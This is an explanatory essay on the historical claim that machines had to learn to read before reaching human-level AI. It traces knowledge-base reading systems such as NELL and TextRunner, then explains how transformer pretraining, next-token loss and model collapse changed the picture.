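# Language understanding as a missing breakthrough on the way to human-level AI

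## The claim that machines had to learn to read first

In artificial intelligence, natural language understanding means working out what a text says and implies well enough to answer questions about it, draw conclusions from it or act on it. Machine reading is the more ambitious aim of building a program that acquires knowledge from ordinary books, articles and web pages without human help. Until about 2020, many researchers believed that AI could not come near human level until machines could read, and that nobody yet had the ideas about meaning and knowledge needed to make that possible.

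Human-level AI here means AI that can do about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, though the term is imprecise. The philosopher Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, drew on surveys that defined it as machine intelligence that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of the book in the same year, pointed out that a machine at least as good as people at every mental skill would be much better than them at many. It also matters whether the machine does the work at any price or at the price of a human worker.

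Language models now do most machine reading. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Current models are neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large number of numerical weights. They use a design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. For language models, training starts with pretraining, the largest phase, in which the model learns to predict text. Two of the main statements of the claim that machines had to learn to read first came out in 2019, two years after the transformer.

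### The argument in four premises

No single author laid the argument out step by step, but together its main statements supply four premises and a conclusion:

1. Text holds most human knowledge.
2. A machine could not, in practice, rediscover that knowledge from raw sensory data.
3. Reading takes a grasp of sentence meaning, of reference and of the situation a text describes, along with a good deal of background knowledge.
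4. Existing methods offered no route to these abilities.

Therefore new ideas about language had to come before human-level AI.

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) gives the clearest defence of the premises about text and sensory data. Russell puts language and common sense first among the conceptual breakthroughs he thinks AI still needs. People get a vast amount of their knowledge from what others pass down in language. A machine that really understood language could acquire what more than a hundred billion people have learned over tens of thousands of years. Russell thinks it impractical to expect a machine to work all that out again from its own sensors.

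Some of this knowledge lies in the vocabulary itself. Russell compares copper with "arglebarglium", his made-up name for an equally large collection of atoms picked at random from the universe. Copper has a density, a melting point and practical uses, but there is essentially nothing to say about arglebarglium. So a learner who picks up the word "copper" also picks up the discovery that this way of dividing up matter supports general laws. A creature whose words were all like "arglebarglium" would never find the regularities it needed to predict anything.

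Russell's account of how gravitational waves were detected adds to the case against starting from raw data. On 14 September 2015, detectors in Washington and Louisiana registered a tiny distortion of space from the merger of two black holes. The researchers recognised it because they had used general relativity to calculate what the signal should look like, and that theory drew on centuries of earlier concepts such as mass and force. Russell denies that any machine could learn by making a single inference from all the sensory data humans have ever had to a hypothesis about the detectors' readings, though in principle the whole history could be described that way. Scientists built on the written findings of their predecessors, whose sensory experience they could not access.

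A reading machine would be valuable because of how much it could read. Russell estimated that a person can read and understand about one book a week, so one reader would need nearly three million years to finish the 150 million books ever written. A machine could read them all in a few hours, because it can read many at once and runs faster with more chips. Russell thought that even a system that read shallowly, extracting simple factual statements and combining them across all languages, would probably be far more powerful than a search engine. Marcus and Davis (2019), in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of *Rebooting AI*, make a similar case from medicine, where journals publish seven thousand papers a day and no doctor can keep up. They argue that machines still cannot make use of most of the world's written knowledge, even when it is online.

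The argument so far concerns knowledge that people have put into words. Bostrom quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's observation that AI had managed most of what requires thinking but failed at most of what people and animals do without thinking. Animals see and move without reading, so text may not be the main source of those abilities. Leaving them out matters less if human-level AI means competence at intellectual tasks.

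Three terms help explain the premise about what reading takes. Compositionality means that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it is about. A situation model is a reader's running record of who and what is in a text, how they are related and what has changed; Marcus and Davis call it a cognitive model. They describe an exchange that a doctor sent them. The doctor asks whether the patient gets chest pain with exertion, and the patient points to their chest and says it felt like an elephant was sitting there when they were cutting the yard last week.

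The answer is plainly yes. To reach it, a reader has to assemble the reply from its parts, connect the feeling to this patient's chest and understand that it happened during the mowing. The reader also has to know that mowing is exertion, that elephants are heavy, that being crushed hurts and that a real elephant would have done far more damage. None of that background is in the words. This poses a practical difficulty for the argument, because a machine would need such knowledge to read but would have to read to get it.

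Marcus and Davis concluded that computers were "still functionally illiterate" after six decades of AI, and that deep learning would not solve the problem. Deep learning finds correlations, such as those between pictures and labels. They argued that it had no direct way to build a sentence's meaning from its parts and no good way to bring in background knowledge. They also argued that it stopped once it had converted an input into an output, so it did not keep a model of a story as the story went along.

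They granted that deep learning had greatly improved machine translation, but attributed this to peculiarities of the task. The Canadian parliament must publish its proceedings in both French and English, so programs have an enormous number of matched sentences to learn from, and French words mostly have English counterparts in a fairly predictable order. But when a program answers questions about a text, the right answer may have no obvious relation to the text's words, and no collection of questions and answers was anywhere near as large as the parliamentary record.

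Classical AI, in which programmers write down symbols and rules, handled composition and situation models better, but it learned poorly from data, and language is too complex for anyone to encode entirely by hand. Both approaches lacked common sense, the ordinary knowledge of how people, places and objects behave. Marcus and Davis thought this was the real reason computers could not read. They did not think the problem was insoluble, but they thought solving it was far beyond what the field had managed.

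Russell's case for new ideas was broader. He argued that more engineers, more data and bigger computers would not produce human-level AI, because a faster machine just gives the wrong answer more quickly. In his view, even a single team of the leading experts, with unlimited resources and all the best existing ideas combined, would build a system that broke in the real world.

This part of the argument is the most open to objection. The failures of existing programs show the limits of those programs at their existing size, but not what similar methods would do with far more text and computing power. Marcus and Davis have the better case, since they point to features of deep learning that size alone would not obviously change. But they assume that machinery for composition and situation models must be built into a system, and their objection would not apply to a network that learned to do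 something equivalent through training. Their point about the missing collection of questions and answers has a similar gap, because pretraining trains a system to predict the next word, and any text supplies the right answers for that.

### AI-completeness

A shorter argument treats language understanding as AI-complete, meaning as hard as building human-level AI. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, traces the term to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s. It is modeled on "NP-complete" from the theory of computation. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and if every other problem with that property can be quickly translated into it, so a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve them all.

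The entry *AI-complete* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives as examples a system that sees as well as a human and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. According to the 1991 version, all attempts had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" that these problems seemed to require. The 2003 version has the same sentence with the year changed.

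In 2014 Bostrom reported a common opinion that language understanding and common sense, at a fully human level, are AI-complete. He wrote that this meant anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as a human adult would in all likelihood either have already built one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be "but a very short step" away.

Bostrom compares language to chess. In the late 1950s, several experts thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect, since good play seemed to require abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's thinking. A special-purpose algorithm that could do nothing but play chess turned out to be enough. People who called language AI-complete expected that no such algorithm would be enough for language. They should have been more cautious, because the chess experts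 had expected the same of chess. Bostrom found it tempting to speculate that a surprisingly simple algorithm might be enough even for general reasoning.

Yampolskiy quotes an argument for this claim from a 1992 encyclopedia of AI. Shapiro reasoned there that understanding language requires encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. But knowing what is in an encyclopedia is not enough to plan a project or find a proof.

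One reader of Bostrom made much the same complaint in an online discussion in 2014. The word "complete" sounds technical because complexity theorists use it for things they prove by reduction, which means showing how a solver for one problem yields a solver for another. The reader objected that nobody had described how to turn an AI with perfect language understanding into one that proved theorems or did philosophy. In the reader's view, people had observed that language and AI are both very hard and concluded that they are the same problem. The reader guessed that a real reduction, if there was one, would involve teaching the machine in words, as one teaches a child. The reader also suggested that some problems, such as perfect machine translation, might remain unsolved until human-level AI arrives and still be of no help in building it.

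Yampolskiy had tried to supply reductions of this kind. He counts as an AI problem anything that some human mind can solve. Such a problem is AI-complete if every other AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time, which means roughly that the conversion time does not grow too fast as problems get longer. He starts from the Turing test, in which a machine must answer an examiner as a human would. Any problem that a human can solve can be written out, along with its solution, as strings of characters. The examiner can then pose the problem as a question and expect the solution as the answer, so a machine that could pass every such test could solve every such problem. Human-level question answering is also AI-complete, provided that questions may draw on earlier ones. Chess is not, because a starting position on a board can encode only limited information.

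The reduction works, but largely because its definitions are so broad. If answering questions includes responding properly to "prove this theorem", then a perfect question answerer can prove theorems by definition. A machine that read a textbook and gave an accurate account of its contents would understand language in an ordinary sense but might still fall well short of Yampolskiy's standard. He listed natural language understanding itself only as a strong candidate for AI-completeness, without a proof. Another participant in the 2014 discussion accepted the claim about language but thought it rather trivial, because a machine that matched a competent speaker would need most of the speaker's other abilities too.

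AI-completeness also gives no reason to begin with language. If seeing and reading are both AI-complete, they are equally hard, and solving vision would help just as much in reaching human-level AI.

### Three claims often run together

The view that machines had to learn to read first combines three claims: that language understanding is necessary for human-level AI, that it is sufficient or nearly so, and that achieving it requires a conceptual advance. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

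Human-level AI must be able to read by definition, since reading is one of the intellectual tasks that people do. The argument about text depends on the stronger claim that a machine must learn to read early because it needs reading to acquire much of the rest of human-level ability. Russell holds this view because he sees no other feasible way for a machine to get the knowledge it needs. Marcus and Davis come close to it when they complain that researchers gave up on story understanding for more approachable problems, such as web search and recommendation engines, none of which brought general AI significantly closer.

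Bostrom's "very short step" implies that reading as well as an adult is nearly sufficient for human-level AI, which supports a much bolder forecast than the claim that it is necessary. If he was right, a machine that could read that well would be a sign that human-level AI had arrived or was about to. Other obstacles would remain if reading is only necessary.

After language, Russell's list of obstacles continues with the cumulative learning of concepts and theories, the discovery of high-level actions, and the management of a machine's own thinking. He called the discovery of high-level actions the most important step towards human-level AI. People plan a journey in a dozen or so such actions, like buying a plane ticket, instead of in millions of muscle movements, and they inherit most of these actions from their language and culture. Russell wanted a machine that could find them for itself,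 including useful ones that it could not learn by reading because no human has discovered or named them. He kept to this ranking in an interview, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, where he named "real, rather than superficial" understanding of language first among the missing breakthroughs but called reasoning and planning over long time scales the most important.

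Marcus and Davis were the firmest that a conceptual advance was needed. Bostrom's view fits either answer, since two problems can be equally hard whether the solution is a deep new theory or a simple algorithm that everyone has overlooked. Russell had put language first on his list of breakthroughs, yet he suspected that no single breakthrough would get machines reading. He thought the basic process of bootstrapping was right, in which a program uses the facts it knows to interpret new sentences, learns new ways of expressing facts, and so can read more. The programs of his day failed because most of what they picked up was false, and false beliefs caused further misreadings. He thought a good supply of hand-entered knowledge would help. Richer representations of events, causes and other people's beliefs, together with better handling of uncertainty about what words and sentences mean, might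 eventually make the process sustain itself.

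## Machine reading before large language models

Before large language models, most systems that learned from text were pipelines that built a knowledge base, a store of facts that a program can search and reason over. One program worked out the grammar of a sentence, another turned the result into a formal statement, a third added the statement to the knowledge base, and a fourth drew conclusions. An error at any stage carried over to the next.

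### One sentence through the pipeline

*Machine Reading at the University of Washington*, by Poon, Christensen and colleagues, gives the example sentence "kale contains calcium", which is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

1. A parser labels the grammar. "Kale" is the subject, "contains" the verb and "calcium" the object.
2. A second program writes this as a logical form, kale(x) ∧ calcium(y) ∧ contains(x, y), which means that x is kale, y is calcium and x contains y. Many systems kept only a triple of subject, relation and object: (kale, contains, calcium).
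3. The triple goes into the knowledge base. If the base already holds (calcium, helps prevent, osteoporosis), the program has to match the two mentions of calcium and link the triples.
4. A rule combines them: if X contains Y and Y helps prevent Z, then X helps prevent Z. The program can now add that kale helps prevent osteoporosis, even if no text states it.

The rule in the last step is only a rule of thumb. Seawater contains water, and water helps prevent dehydration, but drinking seawater makes dehydration worse. So a program that applies the rule can store falsehoods even if it reads every sentence correctly.

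Rewording causes trouble earlier, when the program extracts the triple. "Calcium is found in kale" expresses the same fact, but the parser now makes calcium the subject, and the triple becomes (calcium, is found in, kale). A search for things that contain calcium will miss it, and the rule about prevention will not apply. The program has to treat "is found in" as "contains" with the arguments swapped, and English has many more ways to express this fact.

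One response was to convert different wordings of the same content into nearly identical representations before storing them. Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues argued for this approach in *Learning by Reading* (2009), using examples from Bridge, a system built at the research company PARC. The approach moves the difficulty to the conversion step, which must already handle each kind of rewording.

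### The prototypes

In the mid-2000s, a group at the University of Texas at Austin and language researchers at the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in California combined three existing systems into one reading system. They gave it texts about the human heart, written in ordinary English at about the level of Wikipedia. According to the *Learning by Reading* project page of UT Austin's Knowledge Systems Group, the system started with about 700 general concepts, such as Enter and Container. The researchers added ten more that heart texts rely on, such as Pump and Muscle.

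The group knew that understanding language and merging knowledge were both unsolved problems, but thought that combining them might make each easier. What the program had already stored would help it interpret the next sentence, and it might progress from general knowledge to expertise. Barker, Agashe and colleagues (2007) described the prototype in an earlier paper, *Learning by Reading*. After trying it on about 80 texts about the heart and some "confuser" texts, they concluded that the technology was mature enough to start building unified reading systems.

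The detailed results for the language half are less encouraging. Mulkar, Hobbs and Hovy (2007), in *Learning from Reading Syntactically Complex Biology Texts*, showed the system turning "Oxygenated blood returns to the heart" into nine triples. These record a returning event, with blood as the thing that returns and the heart as its destination. They also record that something unnamed in the sentence oxygenates the blood.

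The system did badly on a sentence with two clauses, which describes the heart as a pump and adds that it supplies blood to different parts of the body. The parser failed to connect the clauses, so the twelve triples included an act of supplying but not what did the supplying or what it supplied. The knowledge base could identify only two of the triples and built no model of the heart from them.

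Mulkar and colleagues repaired such sentences with abduction, which means looking for the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions. They wrote rules by hand stating that a heart is a device, blood is a fluid, and devices supply fluids. The program then scored the possible readings, with lower scores being better. A reading in which a device supplies a chemical scored six, because nothing in the sentence was a chemical. One in which a device supplies a fluid scored five, because the heart and the blood filled both roles. With these gaps closed, the knowledge base identified seven concepts and built models of "heart" and "supply". The method could also link things that should have stayed separate. A heart and a lung are both devices, so the researchers had to add a check to stop the program from treating them as the same thing.

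The knowledge base could match the triples from all eight sentences that Mulkar and colleagues used during development. After they added about fifteen rules, it matched 16 of the next 17. They then tested ten new sentences without changing the system. Five matched, and only two produced a model. They found this encouraging, but the drop suggests that the earlier success depended heavily on rules written for particular sentences. In a further test on 22 sentences, abduction raised the number of triples from 490 to 552 and the number that the knowledge base accepted from 304 to 350, which meant that more than a third were still rejected.

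Kenneth Forbus's group at Northwestern University made the texts easier instead, because adults teach children in simple language first. For *A Prototype System that Learns by Reading Simplified Texts* (Forbus, Riesbeck and colleagues, 2007), they rewrote 62 stories about the Middle East in simple sentences and labelled the topics by hand. Their program, Learning Reader, started with knowledge from ResearchCyc, a very large hand-built knowledge base.

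Learning Reader matched phrases against stored patterns instead of fully analyzing each sentence. In "an attack occurred in Baghdad", the word "attack" leads to the concept of an attack, which the knowledge base lists as a kind of event, and "Baghdad" leads to a place. The phrase matches the pattern of an event followed by "occurred in" and a place, so the program records that the attack happened in Baghdad. It searches for an existing entry for an attack in Baghdad and creates a new one only if it finds none.

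The program had more than 28,000 patterns, but it got facts from only about 7 of the 15 sentences in an average story, even though people had simplified the stories for it. It had done almost as well with just 1,000 patterns that the researchers had picked to suit these stories.

The researchers tested what the system had learned by asking it questions in eleven fixed forms, such as where an event occurred or who was involved. They also tried a component called the Ruminator, which went back over the stories and deduced further facts. In one condition, it also accepted guesses based on similar past cases.

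| Condition | Questions answered | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 10% | 100% |
| After reading | 37% | 99.7% |
| After reading and deduction | 50% | 99.3% |
| With guesses by analogy as well | 60% | 90.8% |

The program learned from reading, but the first row overstates the gain. The researchers built the questions around whatever was in the knowledge base after reading, so some questions concerned people and events that the program had no entry for beforehand. The last row shows that when the program went beyond strict deduction, about half of the extra answers were wrong. In one run it classed Sudan as a military person. Forbus and colleagues asked whether repeated reading and reflection would reduce such errors or amplify them. They called this a fundamental problem for the field and left it to later experiments.

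### Open Information Extraction

Oren Etzioni's group at the University of Washington accepted shallower understanding to process text at a larger scale. In 2006 it urged AI researchers to work on machine reading. DFKI's *Machine Reading & Open Information Extraction* (2011), a set of slides based on Etzioni's work, expresses the aim as a formula in which a program reads a body of text C, combines it with background beliefs B, and produces a new set of beliefs B′.

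Most earlier extraction programs needed a list of relations in advance, such as "is the capital of", and searched for instances of each. Open Information Extraction instead took whatever phrase linked two things in a sentence as the relation between them, so it could find relations that nobody had listed.

In *Open Information Extraction from the Web*, Banko and colleagues ran such a program, TextRunner, over nine million web pages. They compared it with KnowItAll, the group's earlier system, on ten common relations. Both found about 11,500 correct facts, but TextRunner's error rate was 12%, compared with 18% for KnowItAll. In the time KnowItAll took to look for a handful of relations, TextRunner found orders of magnitude more kinds of relations. Its 11 million most probable triples included over a million concrete facts.

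TextRunner mainly handled simple sentences, and it relied on repetition. A triple that turns up once may be a mistake, but one that turns up on hundreds of pages is probably right, and at least one of those pages is likely to state the fact in a simple sentence. This works well for common knowledge but much less well for a finding that appears in a single specialist paper, and such findings were supposed to provide much of the value of a reading machine.

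The Washington group also built programs that analysed sentences more deeply. Poon and colleagues reported that one of them, USP, gave more than three times as many correct answers to questions about biomedical papers as TextRunner did, and that another, LOFT, gave more than six times as many. Neither could process nearly as much text as TextRunner.

### Bootstrapping and semantic drift

All of these programs needed knowledge to read, but knowledge comes largely from reading. Russell calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. The proposed solution was bootstrapping, in which a program would start with easy text and work up to harder text.

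Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, worked out an influential version in 1998 and applied it to books in *Extracting Patterns and Relations from the World Wide Web* (Brin, 1999). The program starts with a few known pairs of author and title and finds web pages where both appear. It records the wording or layout around them and searches for the same pattern elsewhere to find new pairs. These lead to new patterns, and the process repeats.

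The same process can spread a mistake. Suppose a program is collecting women's first names and has found Rose and Iris. It searches for phrases around those words, and some of the phrases come from gardening pages. When it uses those phrases to find more names, it adds "tulip". Murphy and Curran, in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, use the term semantic drift for this shift in meaning away from the terms the program started with.

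Curran and colleagues had proposed a remedy in 2007. The program collects several categories at once and treats them as mutually exclusive, so the list of flowers helps to keep flowers out of the list of names. This method can make mistakes with words like Rose, which is both a flower and a name.

Errors can build up quickly over repeated rounds of reading. If each round keeps 90% of the correct beliefs correct and nothing repairs the rest, the correct share after *n* rounds is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 59% after five rounds and 35% after ten. In a real program, the rate of decline may vary. Losses speed up if false beliefs cause more misreadings, while checks and human corrections slow them down.

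### NELL

Russell thought the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, was probably the most ambitious bootstrapping project of its time. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010, aiming for it to read the web around the clock and get better at reading each day. In *Raising a Computer*, Mitchell presented this as a route to strong AI, by which he meant raising machines that learn many different things over years with some human guidance.

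Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, described the first version. The researchers gave it 123 categories, such as cities and sports teams, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. Each came with 10 to 15 examples. Four learning programs then looked for more:

- One learned phrases that signal a category or relation, such as "mayor of X".
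- One searched the web for lists and tables that contained known examples.
- One judged noun phrases by their form, including capital letters and word endings.
- One looked for rules in the stored facts and used them to infer others.

The design was meant to stop drift by coupling the learners, so that each one's results constrained the others. If two learners are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong about the same item 1% of the time. Another program accepted a fact if one learner gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several learners proposed it, but rejected facts that contradicted existing ones, so something already recorded as a city could not become an athlete. The researchers called the accepted facts beliefs.

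After 67 days NELL had 242,453 beliefs, and Carlson and colleagues estimated from samples that 74% were correct. The accuracy of new beliefs fell from about 90% in the first 22 rounds of reading to 71% in the next 22 and 57% in the last 22. That is a loss of roughly 1% per round, so coupling seems to have helped a good deal, but it did not stop the decline. This version also could not withdraw a belief once it had accepted it.

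NELL's best-known failure began when it added "Internet cookies" to a previously good list of baked goods. Because it had seen a sentence about somebody deleting Internet cookies, it took the phrase "I deleted my files" as a sign that files were probably baked goods too. Engadget's *NELL machine learning system could easily beat you at Trivial Pursuit* (2010) quotes Mitchell calling the result a "whole avalanche of mistakes".

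Mitchell corrected the entry and restarted the category. By late 2010, according to Carnegie Mellon's *NELL*, the team was spending a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors. The case also points to a weakness in coupling, which protects only against errors the learners do not share. All four learned from the same knowledge base, so a false belief in it could mislead them all.

Over the following years, NELL grew to cover 293 categories and 461 relations, and it became able to delete beliefs. By 2018 it had acquired over 120 million beliefs, but Russell points out that it had confidence in only about 3% of them. The term "belief" had become looser by then, and most of the 120 million were candidates still under evaluation. In July 2017, about 3.8 million of 117 million beliefs met the standard for high confidence, which was close to the prototype's standard for accepting a belief.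 These high-confidence beliefs were still about sixteen times as many as the prototype had accepted.

More than 95% of NELL's thousand most confident entries were correct for rivers and for body parts, but fewer than half were correct for the capitals of countries. It had learned that phrases ending in "layer" name positions in sports teams, so it listed "cloud layer" as one. Russell mentions that human experts had to remove beliefs such as that Nepal is also called the United States and that "value" is a farm product.

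People did a lot of this cleaning, marking beliefs as wrong about 85,000 times over the first 802 rounds. The researchers did most of it in the first two years, and later most corrections came from visitors to the project's website and followers on Twitter.

NELL did better than Russell's general description of bootstrapping, in which mostly false beliefs produce still more false ones. The team had versions of the program from different dates between 2010 and 2016 read the same text, and checked the results by hand. Later versions read more accurately, and people were correcting them less often. But people had chosen the original categories, introduced harder kinds of learning when they judged the program ready, and removed errors throughout. NELL therefore shows that a bootstrapping program can improve with regular human help, but not that a machine can learn to read by itself.

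Progress also became harder. Early on, NELL picked up the emotions people often write about, such as gladness and loneliness. Later it added "incredible lightness" and some phrases that did not name emotions at all. It had most country names within a few hundred rounds but kept searching for more.

Mitchell's team also identified a more basic limit. A program that only reads can check its beliefs against each other and against more text, but not against the world. Its beliefs could become steadily more consistent without becoming more correct, and nobody knew in general when greater consistency would guarantee greater correctness.

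### Proposals for making the loop work

In 2019, Russell thought machines were still a long way from reading books. IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could extract simple information from clearly stated facts but could not combine many sources through long chains of reasoning. Russell's example of a task still out of reach was to read every document available at the end of 1973 and assess, with explanations, the likely outcome of the impeachment process against President Nixon.

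Learning Reader had already tried one of Russell's remedies, starting from hand-coded knowledge, with mixed results. That knowledge came from ResearchCyc, which expresses facts using about 9,000 predicates, or terms for properties and relations. Learning Reader's 28,000 phrase patterns covered only 13% of these predicates. Besides entering knowledge by hand, someone therefore also had to connect it to the ways people express it in words.

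NELL's triples show why Russell also wanted richer representations of facts. The triples had no place for dates, so when Carlson and colleagues checked NELL's first version, they had to count a team's former coach as a correct answer to who coaches it. The Nixon example would require a program to represent who knew what, when they knew it and why they acted. Russell also suggested handling uncertainty about meaning better. That might have limited the damage from the cookie mistake, because a program that treated both senses of "cookie" as possible would have had less reason to reclassify files.

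The NELL team wanted the program to monitor its own accuracy and choose what to work on next. The team also wanted methods that would analyse a single passage closely, so that NELL would no longer depend on finding the same fact on many web pages. At the Allen Institute for AI, Project Aristo was working towards programs that could read textbooks and pass school science exams.

Most of these proposals kept the knowledge base and tried to fill it with better facts. The NELL team had also begun experimenting with vectors, lists of numbers that a neural network learns to assign to words so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. One component used them to sort new noun phrases into the 293 categories and was right 88% of the time. The team thought vectors might eventually change how the program represented knowledge. Any point in a continuous space of numbers could stand for a relation,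 so people would no longer have to approve relations one at a time.

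## How predicting text replaced the knowledge base

Pretraining does away with the knowledge base. Nobody chooses categories or relations for the program, and it stores no triples. It predicts the next token in a passage, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its weights. A large model repeats this over trillions of tokens.

### From text to a prediction

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The pieces need not mean anything by themselves. Each token has a number (here 359, 71 and 66291), which the model uses to look up its vector. These vectors start random and change during training.

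At this point, "bat" has the same vector in a sentence about baseball as in one about caves. The transformer adjusts it to the context by an operation called attention. The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned weights, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another's key determines how much the first token takes from the second, and the value is what it takes. If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the formula is:

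Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when one token's query points in a similar direction to the other's key. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing with *d*. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing the results by their sum. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

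In the phrase "a baseball bat", the query for "bat" might have scores of 0 with "a", 2 with "baseball" and 1 with "bat" itself. Softmax turns these into weights of 9%, 67% and 24%. The update to the vector for "bat" therefore comes mostly from "baseball", and the new vector can lose the features related to animals.

During pretraining, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because otherwise the model would have access to the token it is supposed to predict. A transformer runs many attention operations in parallel, processes each resulting vector separately in a further layer, and repeats this block many times. It then converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

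Before transformers, neural networks for language usually read one word at a time and stored what they had read in a single fixed-size vector. By the end of a novel, such a network had overwritten or compressed most of the early chapters. Attention gives a transformer direct access to every earlier token in its context window. It also lets the model process all positions at once during training, so a passage of 1,001 tokens provides 1,000 predictions in a single pass. This made it practical to train on very large collections of text.

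### Scoring the prediction

Training needs a number, called the loss, that measures how bad a prediction was. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After seeing "I really like", the model gives "chocolate" some probability, and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the probability is 0.02, the loss is 3.91. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. At a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

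The cross-entropy loss is the average of this number over all *T* tokens of a text:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. Researchers also report the perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.91 gives a perplexity of 50, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2. An untrained model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 would have a loss of about 11.8.

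After each batch of text, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and the program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The correction is larger when the model was further from the right answer. For the correct token's score, the correction is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave that token, which is 0.98 if it gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.02 and 0.5 if it gave it 0.5.

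A model's loss also measures how well it can compress text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) points out that if a model gives a token probability p, encoding that token takes −log₂ p bits. "Chocolate" takes 5.6 bits at a probability of 0.02 and one bit at 0.5. A model with a lower loss can therefore store the same text in less space, which requires it to exploit regularities in the text.

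Some of these regularities are shallow. A model can learn from almost any English text that a noun phrase is likely to follow "The heart is a pump that supplies". To give "blood" in particular a high probability, it must have learned something about hearts, or at least about what people write after the word "heart". People dispute how much of this amounts to knowledge, but the loss falls when the model predicts the word correctly, and nobody had to write a rule stating that the heart is a device and blood a fluid.

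### Why errors need not build up

NELL's accuracy fell because it learned from its own conclusions, so one mistake about cookies led to others. In pretraining, the right answer is always the next token in the text. A wrong prediction affects how the weights change, but it isn't added to the data or to the context for the next prediction, which contains only the writer's words.

Suppose a model treats computer files like muffins. It will give too little probability to the words that actually follow "I saved the files to", so its loss on such sentences will be high. Training on each further text about computers will adjust the weights to reduce the mistake.

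Pretraining keeps the part of bootstrapping that Russell thought was right. What a model learns from easy text helps it with harder text, because once it handles grammar, it can reduce its loss further only by picking up subtler patterns. Pretraining also makes the chicken-and-egg problem less severe, because a model can start with poor predictions and learn from a sentence before understanding it.

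The second difference is that nobody has to choose a formal language for facts. A pipeline had to reduce "kale contains calcium" and "calcium is found in kale" to the same triple, but for a language model both sentences are text to predict. The text also includes dates, doubts and reported opinions, which NELL's triples had no place for. The vectors can come to represent whatever helps with prediction, including distinctions no programmer had a name for.

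Like NELL, though, a model in pretraining is checked only against more text, not against the world. The model's mistakes cannot corrupt that text, because people wrote it, but people write many things that are false.

### What the method gives up

When NELL made a mistake about cookies, Mitchell could find the entry and correct it. A language model has no such entry, because what it learned is spread over billions of weights set automatically during training. Keller and Eisenmann note that researchers cannot predict all of a model's abilities even from a full description of the hardware, the algorithm and the training objective. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He calls this process "less interpretable" than designing software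 for particular abilities. Researchers can recover some facts from a model's internal activations, but they have to search for them because the model does not come with a list.

Pretraining also does not separate truth from falsehood. Suppose that seven out of ten writers continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and three with "Sydney". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3, its average loss on these sentences is 0.61, the lowest possible. If it gives "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01, its average loss rises to 1.39. A model that is confident of the truth scores worse than one that repeats the writers' mistakes as often as they make them.

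A model can still learn which statements are reliable. Encyclopedias give "Canberra" more consistently than quiz forums do, so a model that recognizes which kind of text it is reading can predict both better. But the loss does not train it to prefer the encyclopedia's answer when somebody asks it a question. NELL could at least record that it had classified a statement as false. Developers of language models have to add a preference for true answers in later training.

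### Training on model-written text

The protection against drift depends on people having written the text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate is based on a sample of more than five million pages crawled between 2019 and 2026, and is corrected for errors in AI-text detection. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since the start of 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked ones.

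The web is the largest source of training text, and models wrote some of its pages. Developers filter what they collect, so the share of model-written pages in their data may be quite different from the share on the web, but some will get through. A model trained on these pages learns to predict tokens that an earlier model chose, so it can learn that model's errors. Researchers call the resulting decline in quality "model collapse".

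In a simple version of the process, words can be lost by chance even if no model makes a mistake. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of the original text. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly then generates a thousand words to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word won't appear in them. If it doesn't, a successor that copies the frequencies exactly will give it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. Rare words tend to disappear first, and after enough generations only one word is left.

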